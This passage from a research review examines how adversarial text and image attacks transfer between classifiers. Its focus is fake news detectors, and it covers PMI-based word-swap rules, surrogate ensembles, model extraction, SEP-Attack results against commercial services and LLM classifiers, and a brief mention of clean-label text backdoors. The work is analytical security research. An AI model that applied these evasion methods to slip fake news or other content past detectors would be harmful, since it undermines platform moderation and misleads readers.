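They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data and the model, such a shift must fool any sufficiently accurate classifier at least some of the time. The linear, quadratic and fully connected models met these conditions, but the convolutional network, which was the most resistant to the shift, did not.

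The method also worked on Android malware, repeating the "insider" swap on a larger scale with real data. When features are either present or absent, the difference between the class averages is the difference in how often each feature occurs in the two classes. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features per app lowered accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

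Tramèr and colleagues then showed that adversarial examples don't always transfer between accurate models that are each easy to fool. They altered two pixels in the centre of every picture so that the pair had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Neither pixel alone indicates the digit, so a linear model, which adds up pixels separately, can't use the pattern. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels together, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly.

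Before this alteration, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the linear and quadratic models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but in different ways, even though they had learned from exactly the same pictures. Ordinary faint distortions fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack worked on the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

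The alteration is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real datasets contain anything like it. Text datasets might. A detector that only counts words can't learn that two words matter only in combination, while one that takes word order into account can. Two detectors trained on the same data can therefore learn different patterns, because each learns only those its design can represent.

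### Word statistics as an attack on text

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, come closest to testing all this on text. They trained 63 models, from small recurrent and convolutional networks to BERT, on the standard training sets of two datasets. AG News contains news items sorted by topic, and the other dataset contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Neither is about fake news, but both tasks are text classification, like fake news detection. The study also compares network designs, which is a separate question from the effect of shared data.

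Their attack uses rules for replacing a word with another of similar meaning. Each rule applies only to texts with a certain correct label and has a score for how much the swap should help the attack. They apply the highest-scoring rules first and may replace up to 30% of the words in a text, without querying the target.

They built one set of rules using an ensemble that averaged the outputs of six surrogates. For every word in every training text, they tried each permitted replacement and recorded how far it lowered the ensemble's score for the correct label and raised its scores for the others. They then averaged these changes over all the texts where a given swap was possible to get the number for that rule.

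The second set needs no model at all, only counts from the training set. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,z) = \ln\frac{p(w,z)}{p(w)\,p(z)}$$

Here, $p(w,z)$ is the share of items that contain word $w$ and have label $z$. PMI is zero if the word and label are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they do so less often. In corpus A, PMI is $\ln\frac{0.15}{0.20\times 0.50} = 0.41$ for "insider" and "fake", and −0.69 for "insider" and "real".

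The number for replacing $w$ with $\hat w$ in a text with the correct label $z$ is

$$h = \big[\mathrm{PMI}(w,z)-\mathrm{PMI}(\hat w,z)\big] + \sum_{z'\neq z}\big[\mathrm{PMI}(\hat w,z')-\mathrm{PMI}(w,z')\big].$$

The score $h$ is high when the old word is associated with the correct label and the new word with the other labels. For swapping "insider" with "official" in a fake item, $h$ is 2.20, which is exactly how much the swap lowered the word-counting detector's score. For the same swap in corpus B, $h$ is zero. Choosing swaps by $h$ therefore amounts to attacking a hypothetical word-counting detector trained on the same data.

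Yuan and colleagues print the PMI formula without the logarithm. As printed, it can't give a value above 2 when the two labels are equally common, but they report values above 6 for the film reviews, so they can't have used exactly this formula.

The table gives the average success rate over all 63 models, alongside the rates for two existing attacks that query the target. The rates are shares of sentences, and Yuan and colleagues do not say whether they excluded sentences that a model misclassified before the attack.

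| Attack | AG News | Film reviews | Queries to the target per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from word counts (PMI) | 39.6% | 79.0% | 0 |
| Rules from the ensemble | 69.0% | 87.7% | 0 |
| PWWS, a step-by-step word replacement method | 69.1% | 92.0% | 176 and 98 |
| Genetic algorithm | 82.4% | 95.8% | 381 and 131 |

Word counts alone thus achieved nine tenths of the ensemble's success on film reviews and just under six tenths on AG News. Yuan and colleagues think the ensemble did better because its scores also reflect how neural networks behave and each word's context. The six ensemble members were among the 63 targets, but including them can't have raised the average much. Even if the rules had fooled those six every time, the average for the other 57 on AG News would still be about 66%.

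The ensemble's rules also worked on models outside the ensemble. Yuan and colleagues repeated the procedure for a third task, deciding how one sentence's meaning relates to another's. The rules succeeded 68 to 74% of the time on three models not used before. TextFooler, which needed about 24 queries per text, did about as well.

Some of the rules look like accidents of the training set. According to the listed values, "toilet" occurred only in negative film reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones. That split doesn't reflect a difference in meaning, and words that occur with only one label are often rare. Models trained on exactly the same data can share these chance correlations. Other rules do change meaning. Replacing "average" with "mediocre" makes a review more negative, so a classifier may be right to change its answer. Since up to 30% of the words can be replaced, as many as six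 in a 20-word sentence, some of the successful attacks probably involve real changes of meaning.

The results support the idea that word–label correlations in shared training data can cause transfer, since an attack that uses only those correlations still works fairly often. They don't show how much the sharing contributes, because the study didn't test models trained on other data. Some of the word–label counts would be similar in any collection of film reviews, so rules based on them might work just as well against a model trained on different reviews. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how many labels flip when the same number of words are replaced with random synonyms, which would measure the effect of substitution without any information from the training set.

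## What happens when the training data differs

Le and colleagues did not test MALCOM with a surrogate and a target trained on different data, and left this question to future work. They also did not test comments generated for one topic, such as politics, against a detector trained on another, such as health. They advise platforms to build private training sets and rely less on public sources like GossipCop, but this would help only if different training data weakens the attack.

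Rosenberg and colleagues state in their survey that adversarial examples transfer even between models trained on different datasets. But an attack can lose much of its strength when the training data changes, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

The main experiments that vary the training data use images. What they imply for fake news detectors, which read text, is an inference.

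### Varying the overlap from 0 to 100%

Richards and colleagues used four standard image datasets. Fashion-MNIST has small grey pictures of clothes in 10 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Mini-ImageNet has larger photographs in 100 classes. Within each dataset, the surrogate and the target had the same network design. Without querying the target, the attack moved each picture in up to 1,000 small steps in the direction that raised the surrogate's loss. The target then classified the result.

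Every model was trained on half of the original images, because differences in training set size could have confounded the results. With 60,000 images and no overlap, the surrogate gets 30,000 and the target gets the other 30,000. At 50% overlap, they share 15,000 and each has another 15,000 of its own. At full overlap, both get the same 30,000, and the rest go unused.

Richards and colleagues also varied how many classes the two models shared, because companies don't always disclose every label their systems use. Each model learned half of the classes, for example 50 of the 100 in CIFAR-100, and the two models' sets ranged from identical to almost entirely different. The percentage of shared data refers only to images in the shared classes. If two models share 25 of their 50 classes and every image in them, Richards and colleagues call this 100% shared data, although it is about 50% by the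 overlap formula given earlier.

They measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared classes, averaged over five runs. The table shows the correlation between success and each kind of sharing. A correlation of 1 means success rises in a straight line with the amount shared, and −1 means it falls in a straight line.

| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with shared data | Correlation with shared classes |
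|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, transfer clearly increased with the amount of shared data. On CIFAR-10 it decreased, and the attack did better with no shared data than with full overlap. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this. The CIFAR-100 experiment covered 25 combinations of shared classes and shared data. If the smaller experiments had about as many, a correlation of 0.32 could easily be chance, and −0.43 is only just too large to dismiss as chance. The ten-class results are probably best read as showing no clear relationship.

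A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. With a correlation of 0.8, full overlap could add either 3 or 30 points to the attacker's success.

One possible reason for the difference is the number of training images per class. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST have 5,000 or more, while CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet have about 500 or 600. With few examples, a model picks up more of the chance correlations that only models trained on the same sample share. The networks also went through the 100-class datasets 200 times, compared with 10 or 20 times for the 10-class datasets, which gave them more opportunity to memorise peculiarities of the training data.

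Nobody has tested either explanation. If they are right, fake news detectors may behave more like the CIFAR-100 models, because these detectors learn from a few thousand articles that contain many thousands of different words.

### Unreliable attacks and a masked version

Results varied from run to run, most of all when the models shared few classes. An attacker who gets only one attempt therefore can't rely on the average. On Mini-ImageNet, the average success rate was 35% when the models shared half of the classes and 75% of the data, higher than for any neighbouring combination, including those with more sharing.

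Richards and colleagues suspected that the attack was exploiting "easy" classes. Pushing a picture of a dog towards a similar breed may be the quickest way to make the surrogate misclassify it, but this may have little effect on a target that has never learned that breed. At every step, their masked attack hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes and computes a change to the picture. It repeats this with 100 different selections and averages the changes, so the final picture doesn't depend on any one class.

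With masking, the number of shared classes had almost no effect, and attack success rose steadily with the amount of shared data. This held on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and a single preliminary run on part of ImageNet had a similar result. These results are the study's best evidence that shared training data helps an attacker. They don't cover CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether masking would have reversed the odd result there.

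The masked attack also lets an attacker estimate how well it will work on the real target. The attacker can train two models that share few classes and no images, use one to attack the other, and treat the result as a rough lower bound.

### When adversarial training made things worse

Richards and colleagues repeated the Mini-ImageNet experiment with adversarial training for both the surrogate and the target. Adversarial training normally raises a model's accuracy under attack, but here it lowered the target's accuracy by as much as 5.9 percentage points. The loss was smallest when the two models shared everything and grew as they shared fewer classes (correlation −0.55). It was almost uncorrelated with the amount of shared data (0.01).

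Their explanation is that adversarial training can overfit. The target learns to resist attacks computed on its own classes, but attacks computed on very different classes are unlike anything in its training. However, both models were adversarially trained, so some of the loss may have come from the surrogate. Two studies in the previous section found that adversarially trained surrogates produce attacks that transfer better.

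### What applies to a detector with two labels

A fake news detector and its surrogate both have only the labels "real" and "fake", so they always share all their classes. This rules out the unstable results seen with few shared classes and the conditions that produced the 5.9-point loss. It also makes the masked attack pointless, since hiding one of the two labels leaves only one.

The finding on shared data may also apply to fake news detectors, though the correlations in the table pool all levels of class sharing and don't describe the case where all classes are the same. The experimental design certainly applies. Researchers could train a surrogate and a target on halves of GossipCop that share 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of their articles, and measure how often malicious comments transfer.

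Fake news datasets can define the same label differently, which is the closest they come to a missing class. In GossipCop, "fake" means a low rating from a fact-checker, while in PHEME it means an unverified claim. A surrogate trained on one would learn a somewhat different task from a target trained on the other.

### Eight combinations of matched and mismatched models

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) studied image tasks with two labels, which makes its experiment more like fake news detection. DUMB stands for the three things the study varied: dataset source, model architecture and the balance between the two labels in the training set. Each can be the same or different for the surrogate and the target, which gives eight cases.

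| Case | Data source | Architecture | Label balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same |
| C2 | same | same | different |
| C3 | same | different | same |
| C4 | same | different | different |
| C5 | different | same | same |
| C6 | different | same | different |
| C7 | different | different | same |
| C8 | different | different | different |

Most of MALCOM's transfer tests belong under C3, since four of its five targets had a different design from the surrogate but the same training set.

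The tasks were to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, Alecci and colleagues collected one dataset through Bing and another through Google, removed unsuitable pictures by hand, and kept 10,000 pictures per dataset. They trained three network designs on each dataset at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which gave 24 models per task. They used each model as the surrogate against all 24, with seven attacks, for a total of 12,096 tests across the three tasks. Another 864 tests used simple changes such as blurring, which need no surrogate. The success rate was the share of pictures that the target misclassified after the attack, out of those classified correctly before it.

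The attacks weakened most when the surrogate and target had different architectures. They worked best in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the architectures matched, and many almost stopped working in the other four cases. In those four, simple changes such as covering part of the picture more often worked better.

The most successful method, TIFGSM, was designed to transfer. On the men and women task, its success rate was close to 100% in four of the eight cases. These were presumably the four in which the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, and in two of them the models were trained on different pictures. So with the right attack and the same architecture, using a different data source may reduce the success rate very little.

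Attacks also transferred better when the models were less accurate. They transferred poorly on the bicycle task, where the models' F1 scores were 0.96 to 0.99, and much better on the men and women task, where the scores were 0.82 to 0.95. MALCOM's detectors scored no higher than 0.78, so if the pattern holds for text, they might have been easy to fool even with a surrogate trained on other data.

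When only 20% of the training pictures belonged to one class, the attacks easily made pictures of that class pass as the other, but the reverse was very difficult. A platform's posts probably contain far more real news than fake, so a detector trained on a similar mix might be easier to trick into labelling fake news as real than real news as fake.

### The test of data source

The evidence on data source is the weakest part of the study. Alecci and colleagues conclude that a surrogate trained on other data might reduce transfer. They tested this by comparing attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. In both groups, the surrogate and target were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much that difference reduces transfer.

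Their account of the result is also hard to follow. They write that "the two curves almost overlap" for cats and dogs but differ partly for men and women. They then cite a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs (p = 0.01) as confirmation. A test can detect a difference too small to see in a graph, but they give no test result for men and women, where the difference was visible, so they may have named the wrong task.

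The eight cases allow better comparisons, because in three pairs the cases differ only in data source: C2 and C6, C3 and C7, and C4 and C8. Alecci and colleagues plot the success rates for all of these but don't analyse the pairs. Comparing C1 with C5 would be misleading, because C1 is a white-box attack. There is only one model for each combination of source, design and balance, so the surrogate in C1 is also the target.

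Bing and Google are also fairly similar sources. Both search the same web, and Alecci and colleagues removed duplicates within each dataset but don't mention removing pictures that appeared in both. GossipCop and PHEME differ much more.

### Deepfake detectors

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (January 2026), Serrano, Umlil and Thomas applied the scheme to detectors of manipulated faces. They kept the label balance fixed, which leaves only C1, C3, C5 and C7. They tested five detectors with three attacks on two datasets, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF-V2. PGD changes the image in several small steps, FGSM does it in one, and FPBA, designed for deepfake detectors, also alters the frequency patterns that some detectors use. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified.

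| Case | Surrogate and target | Attacked images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same model | FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| C3 | different models | FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| C5 | same model | Celeb-DF | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| C7 | different models | Celeb-DF | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Serrano and colleagues trained all the surrogates and all the targets on FaceForensics++, so their experiment doesn't test their conclusion that attackers can do significant damage without the defender's data. In C5 and C7, only the attacked images come from another dataset. The table therefore shows how well attacks work on unfamiliar images when surrogate and target share their training data.

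On Celeb-DF images, attacks built on another detector did slightly better than attacks built on the target itself, for all three methods. This is surprising, because the target's own gradients should be the best guide to fooling it. It may be partly because the detectors make many mistakes on Celeb-DF even without an attack. Their average AUC, the chance of rating a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, was 95.4% on FaceForensics++ and 79.8% on Celeb-DF. The success rate counts all images misclassified after the attack, so it probably includes many errors the attack didn't cause.

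The comparison of 60 deepfake detectors described earlier is better evidence here, because it did separate detectors by whether they shared training data.

Serrano and colleagues found that adversarial training on all three attacks lowered the attacks' average success rate on FaceForensics++ images from 85.7% to 1.1% when the surrogate had the same design as the detector, and from 68.7% to 20.1% when it had a different one. On Celeb-DF images, the same training raised the success rate from 53.0% to 59.1% with the same design and from 55.8% to 60.8% with a different one. Adding attacks built on all five designs to the training lowered the different-design rate on FaceForensics++ images further, to 6.2%, but the rate on Celeb-DF images was still about 57%.

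This resembles what Richards and colleagues found, with one useful difference. Here there were only two labels, so missing classes can't be the cause. Adversarial training seems to protect a model mainly on data like its own training data. (Serrano and colleagues also report a relative reduction in success for each kind of training, but its sign doesn't always agree with the success rates, so the figures above are the rates.)

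### Text classifiers with different training sets

There is much less evidence for text. In *SEP-Attack*, a paper on combining several surrogates, Liu (2026) notes that only a few studies have looked at transferable attacks on text. Most of those studies keep the training data the same.

The closest test comes from *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, in which Song, Yu and colleagues looked for natural-sounding phrases that mislead sentiment classifiers. They trained two recurrent networks of the same design, one on short film review extracts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and the other on IMDB film reviews. They also trained a BERT classifier on SST. Phrases found using any of these three models can then be used to attack the recurrent network trained on SST.

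| Surrogate | Drop in accuracy, positive reviews | Drop in accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 62 points | 74 points |
| BERT, same training data | 41 points | 25 points |
| Same design, trained on IMDB | 34 points | 30 points |

On average, the phrases lowered the target's accuracy by 68 points when built on the target itself, 33 points when built on a different design trained on the same data, and 32 points when built on the same design trained on different data. Changing the data weakened the attack about as much as changing the design, and roughly half of the effect remained in either case. That fraction is approximate because the 68-point figure is for eight-word phrases, and the transfer tests may have used other lengths. In the other direction, phrases built on the SST network lowered the IMDB network's accuracy by 29 points on positive reviews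 and 18 on negative ones.

Song and colleagues didn't include a second network with the same design and training data, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from different data and how much from attacking any other model. The two datasets are also closely related, since both consist of film reviews, and many words should go with the same label in both. The phrases contained no words from a standard list of sentiment words, but they could still exploit weaker associations common to all film reviews. Moving from celebrity gossip to health news would be a bigger change.

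### Borrowing the target's labels

Attackers who can query the target can train a surrogate without the target's training data by using its answers as labels for other text. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* Their target classified AG News items by topic with 94.5% accuracy. A surrogate trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are closer to the target's data, reached 90.5%, and one trained on Amazon reviews still reached 88.6%.

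He et al. then built misspelled texts against the CNN and Daily Mail surrogate, and the target misclassified 47.5% of them. This took one query per item in the target's training set, about 112,000 in all. Five times as many queries raised the misclassification rate to 53.6%, and a tenth as many still produced a surrogate with 89.1% accuracy. The surrogate's training text did not have to match the target's, since the target's labels carried much of what it had learned. An attacker who cannot query the target has to get labels elsewhere. If the target's makers took theirs from a fact-checker, the attacker can use the same one. That may be partly as good, but He et al. did not test it.

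*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) reports an even smaller effect of training data in attacks on detectors of machine-written text. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time with a surrogate trained on the target's dataset and 95.7% with one trained on a different dataset. But it queried the target about 63 to 66 times per text. With that much feedback, the attacker can discard changes that work only on the surrogate, so we can't tell from this result how an attack without queries would do.

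*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) cites several studies in which attacks succeeded even though the surrogate was trained on outside data. No published test on fake news detectors appears to change only the surrogate's dataset, topic or period. A realistic test would train the surrogate on last year's news and the detector on this year's.

### How badly fake news detectors generalise

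Indirect evidence comes from studies that test detectors on unfamiliar datasets. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors* (2023) trained a range of models on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. Most did best on the dataset they were trained on. A model trained on COVID-19 news generalised extremely poorly, perhaps because that dataset covers a single subject.

*MegaFake* (2024) is closer to MALCOM because it uses GossipCop. It used language models to write news based on GossipCop items, and detectors trained on the original dataset had below 50% accuracy on the machine-written version. Detectors trained on the machine-written news also did badly on the original. Both datasets covered much the same topics, so the detectors must have relied heavily on how the text was written.

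High scores on a detector's own dataset don't rule this out. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of the popular "Fake and Real News" dataset, points to a large body of work reporting accuracies above 99% on public collections. It also notes that deciding whether a claim is true generally takes evidence from outside the text. Scores that high from text alone suggest that models are using shortcuts, which are patterns that correlate with the label in one dataset but have little to do with truth.

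If each dataset has its own shortcuts, a target trained on a different dataset may never have learned the ones the surrogate relies on. This is the best reason to expect adversarial text to transfer less well between fake news detectors when their training data differs.

A detector's poor accuracy on a new dataset doesn't prove that attacks on it will fail to transfer to detectors trained on that dataset. Accuracy depends on all the words in the dataset, while an attack needs only a few. In corpus A, for example, "insider" goes with fake items and "official" with real ones. If a new corpus had the same counts for those two words but entirely different counts for the rest, the word-counting detector trained on A would do badly on it. Swapping "insider" for "official" could still fool a detector trained on the new corpus.

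Detectors that generalise badly may also be easier to fool. They often classify unfamiliar articles with low confidence, so an attack could change the label even if it only weakly exploits the patterns the detector has learned.

Hate speech detectors can generalise poorly to other datasets without being protected from adversarial text. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven published detectors and tested the two-label ones on each other's datasets. A logistic regression model trained on Wikipedia comments had an F1 score of 0.86 on its own test set and between 0.24 and 0.50 on three sets of tweets. A neural network trained on racist and sexist tweets fell from 0.83 to 0.14 on the Wikipedia comments. When they retrained four designs on the same dataset, the scores were never more than 7 points apart, which shows that the training data mattered far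 more than the design.

All seven detectors were vulnerable to the same simple edits, even though, by the reasoning above, an attack on one should often have failed on the others. The edits were misspellings, changed word boundaries and added harmless words. Combining two of them defeated every detector that read whole words and seriously weakened those that read characters. It also lowered the scores given by Perspective, Google's commercial tool for rating toxic comments.

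These edits didn't depend on patterns found in only one dataset. A misspelled or merged word often falls outside a detector's dictionary, whatever data the detector was trained on. Friendly words are probably associated with harmless comments in almost any dataset. Gröndahl and colleagues built the edits without a surrogate, so their results don't measure transfer in MALCOM's sense. But the results mean that an attacker with the wrong dataset can still exploit weaknesses that most text classifiers share, especially if the classifiers read whole words.

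## How differences between models limit transfer

A surrogate and a target trained on the same labelled articles can still differ in how they split text into units, in architecture, in initial word vectors and in size. Any of these differences can make the target respond differently from the surrogate to the attacker's edits. In the DUMB image experiments, a mismatch in architecture weakened attacks more than anything else did. With text, differences in how the models split their input seem to matter even more.

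### Words, word pieces and characters

Tokenization turns a text into a list of units, called tokens, that the network can process. A word-based detector has a fixed dictionary, usually built from its training data, and replaces all other words with a single "unknown" token. A character-based detector reads letters. BERT and most later language models use word pieces, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into fragments.

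Suppose an attacker replaces "storage" with "warehousing". If "warehousing" is not in a word-based detector's dictionary, the swap has the same effect as deleting "storage". A character-based detector still receives the letters that "warehousing" shares with "warehouse". A word-piece detector receives familiar fragments, whose meaning it may have learned from the large body of text it trained on earlier.

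Yuan and colleagues give an example that fits this account. They replaced "Storage", the first word of a news headline about Hewlett-Packard's earnings, with each of eight other words and measured how far each swap lowered the models' scores for the correct topic. In each word-based model, five of the eight words had identical effects, presumably because none of them was in the dictionary. In the character-based models, those five words had different effects.

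Shared training data therefore helps an attacker in another way. Two word-based detectors that build their dictionaries from the same articles in the same way have the same dictionary, so a substitute word missing from the surrogate's dictionary is also missing from the target's. A detector trained on other articles might have the word in its dictionary. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much this effect contributes to transfer.

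### One factor at a time

For each of their 63 models, Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test items and chose 500 altered texts that had fooled the model. The transfer rate is the share of those 500 that another model also misclassified.

Some targets are easy to fool with text built against almost any surrogate. To account for this, Yuan and colleagues trained a second copy of each target, with the same design but different random starting values, and used the transfer rate between the two copies as the target's base rate. They then changed one feature of the surrogate at a time and measured the gap between the resulting transfer rate and the base rate. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for two attacks: PWWS, which replaces words step by step, and a genetic algorithm.

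| What differs between surrogate and target | AG News, PWWS | Film reviews, PWWS | AG News, genetic | Film reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors (embedding) | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers (capacity) | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the gaps are far smaller for the genetic algorithm. A small gap could mean that the text transfers well to every design, or that it transfers badly even to a copy of the surrogate.

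Among models trained on the same data, text built to fool one word-based convolutional network also fooled a second copy of it 67% of the time and other word-based convolutional networks 51 to 69% of the time. The rate was about 40% for word-based recurrent networks, 22 to 23% for character-based convolutional networks, and 12 to 21% for BERT and two related models.

Character-based models also make poor surrogates. Text built against them fooled other models 27% of the time on average, compared with 35 to 39% for text built against word-based models.

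### Recurrent networks and BERT

The next table shows PWWS transfer rates on AG News, without subtracting the base rate. LSTM (long short-term memory) is a common type of recurrent network. "BERT" is an average over BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT. The other two categories each cover word-based and character-based versions.

| Surrogate | Target: LSTM | Target: convolutional | Target: BERT |
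|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial text transfers better from BERT models to LSTMs than in the other direction. Text built against BERT models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, while text built against an LSTM fooled BERT models 19.0% of the time. Text built against one BERT model fooled the others about twice as often as LSTM text did. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design would therefore do better with a BERT surrogate, because it is much more effective against BERT targets and only slightly less effective against convolutional ones.

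Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models resist transferred attacks because they are pretrained on large amounts of text and use word pieces. They also found that these models base their decisions on more words. For the Hewlett-Packard headline, most of the other models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". Replacing one or two such keywords can fool an LSTM while leaving BERT with enough other evidence. To fool BERT, the attacker probably has to change more of the evidence, including words that the LSTM relies on. This would explain why attacks transfer better from BERT to an LSTM than in the other direction, but the heatmaps supporting this explanation cover only one headline.

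The comparison also can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because BERT differs from an LSTM in tokenization, architecture and size as well. Yuan and colleagues say that pretrained word vectors alone make a model more resistant, but their averages give this little support. Models with random starting vectors misclassified 41.5% of transferred texts. With pretrained vectors, the rate was 41.3% for word2vec, 41.2% for fastText and 38.4% for GloVe.

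The attack based only on word counts in the training set is better evidence about the effect of shared data. On AG News, it succeeded 45% of the time against a representative LSTM, 40% against a convolutional network and 20% against BERT. On film reviews, the rates were 87%, 84% and 45%. Knowing which words go with which label was therefore only about half as useful against BERT as against the other two models. If fake news detectors behave the same way, having the target's training data helps an attacker less against a pretrained detector than against the small networks in MALCOM.

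Backdoor attacks, where the attacker plants examples in the target's training data, show a similar asymmetry. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), examples chosen with one BERT-type model worked well on the others, but those chosen with an LSTM surrogate generally worked less well on BERT-type targets, especially for IMDB film reviews.

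### Comparing these rates with MALCOM's

The transfer rate on AG News averaged about 35% across all types of surrogate and target, so most text built against one model failed on another, even with the same training set. This rate isn't directly comparable to MALCOM's success rate of roughly 90% on unseen detectors, because the two measure different things.

Yuan and colleagues count only texts that had already fooled the surrogate. Le and colleagues don't require this, and their measure starts from a baseline of 54%. The attacks also differ, since PWWS can only replace words with synonyms, while MALCOM writes a whole comment.

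MALCOM's transfer test was also easier because its detectors were less accurate. Its surrogate and targets also all appear to process comments as whole words, so they lacked the difference that most reduced transfer in Yuan and colleagues' tests. A fairer comparison would test MALCOM's comments and PWWS's word swaps on the same word-based and word-piece detectors.

### Why several surrogates work better than one

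An attacker can build text against several surrogates at once, for example by averaging their outputs. The earlier gradient formula helps explain why this improves transfer. In it, the share of the white-box effect that carries over to the target equals the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's gradients.

Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part $c$ that all models share and a quirk $q_i$ of its own. In the simplest case, the quirks all have the same length $\lVert q\rVert$ and are at right angles to $c$ and to each other. Averaging $m$ surrogates leaves $c$ unchanged but partly cancels the quirks, which gives

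$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2/m}\;\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2}}.$$

If the shared part and the quirks are equally long, the cosine is 0.50 with one surrogate, 0.63 with four and 0.65 with six. Adding more surrogates can't raise it above 0.71, because the target has a quirk that no surrogate shares. Real quirks are not independent. Ten word-based LSTMs share many weaknesses that averaging won't remove, so a mixture of designs should work better.

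Yuan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Text built against their ensembles transferred better than text built against single models, though the gains were smaller beyond six members. In some cases, an ensemble's transfer rate exceeded the average rate between two copies of the same design (the base rate). A varied group of surrogates can therefore be more useful to an attacker than knowing the target's exact architecture.

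A genetic algorithm chose the members by searching for groups whose text would fool as many models as possible. These groups usually did better than ones picked by a senior researcher, especially when the groups were small. Most of the chosen groups mixed different architectures and ways of processing text.

### SEP-Attack

Liu extended the ensemble approach in SEP-Attack, which attacks a group of surrogates several times, weighting them differently each time so that the resulting texts don't all depend on the same model. Each attack first replaces more words than the attacker's limit allows, then undoes the replacements that matter least. Finally, the method selects for texts that still work on the surrogates after a few more synonym swaps, since a text that stops working after a tiny change has probably exploited a quirk of those surrogates.

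The tests used five designs: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, an LSTM and TextCNN. For each target, the other four served as surrogates. The attacker could submit up to ten versions of each text, and the attack succeeded if any version changed the target's label from correct to incorrect. The last column shows the results for Yuan and colleagues' replacement rules in the same tests.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack on BERT | on LSTM | on TextCNN | Yuan and colleagues' rules, all three targets |
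|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 58.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 22–24% |
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 78.5% | 75.9% | 38–50% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 93.6% | 82.9% | 43–53% |
| IMDB film reviews | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 26–66% |

BERT was hardly safer than the older designs here. However, the surrogates used against it included RoBERTa and ALBERT, which have similar architectures, so BERT's architecture was only slightly new to the attack.

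An attacker is also more likely to succeed with ten attempts than with one. The attacker doesn't revise the text in response to the target's answers, but a platform would still receive up to ten versions of the same post. The success rates are therefore not comparable with those of attacks that submit a single text.

The replacement rules did much worse in Liu's tests than in Yuan and colleagues' AG News tests, where they succeeded 69% of the time across all 63 models. Liu probably allowed smaller changes to each text. The transfer rate depends heavily on how much the attacker may change each text, even with the same method and dataset.

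SEP-Attack's most distinctive features contribute little to its success. When Liu chose the weights at random, the success rate against BERT was 57.3% on AG News and 89.7% on Yelp. Without the final selection step, it was 58.4% and 92.7%, almost the same as the full method. (The table with these results gives the full method's Yelp score as 99.1%, which is the IMDB figure elsewhere.) Most of SEP-Attack's lead over earlier ensemble attacks must come from how it searches for word replacements or from being able to try several versions.

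Liu also attacked two commercial sentiment services with 100 Yelp reviews. SEP-Attack succeeded 64% of the time against Alibaba's service and 75% against Google's. The best rival methods, which could query the service up to 100 times per text, reached 60% and 37%. With so few reviews, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so SEP-Attack's lead on Alibaba's service could be due to chance. The attacker did not need to know what either company had trained its service on.

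Against three language models that classified texts from a prompt, the rates were lower than against BERT.

| Target | AG News | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

All three models are now old, and none of these tests covers fake news. Some of the successful attacks may also have changed the meaning of the text. In one of Liu's examples, a favourable film review calls the performances "adequate" where the original called them "good".

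### Shared pretrained models

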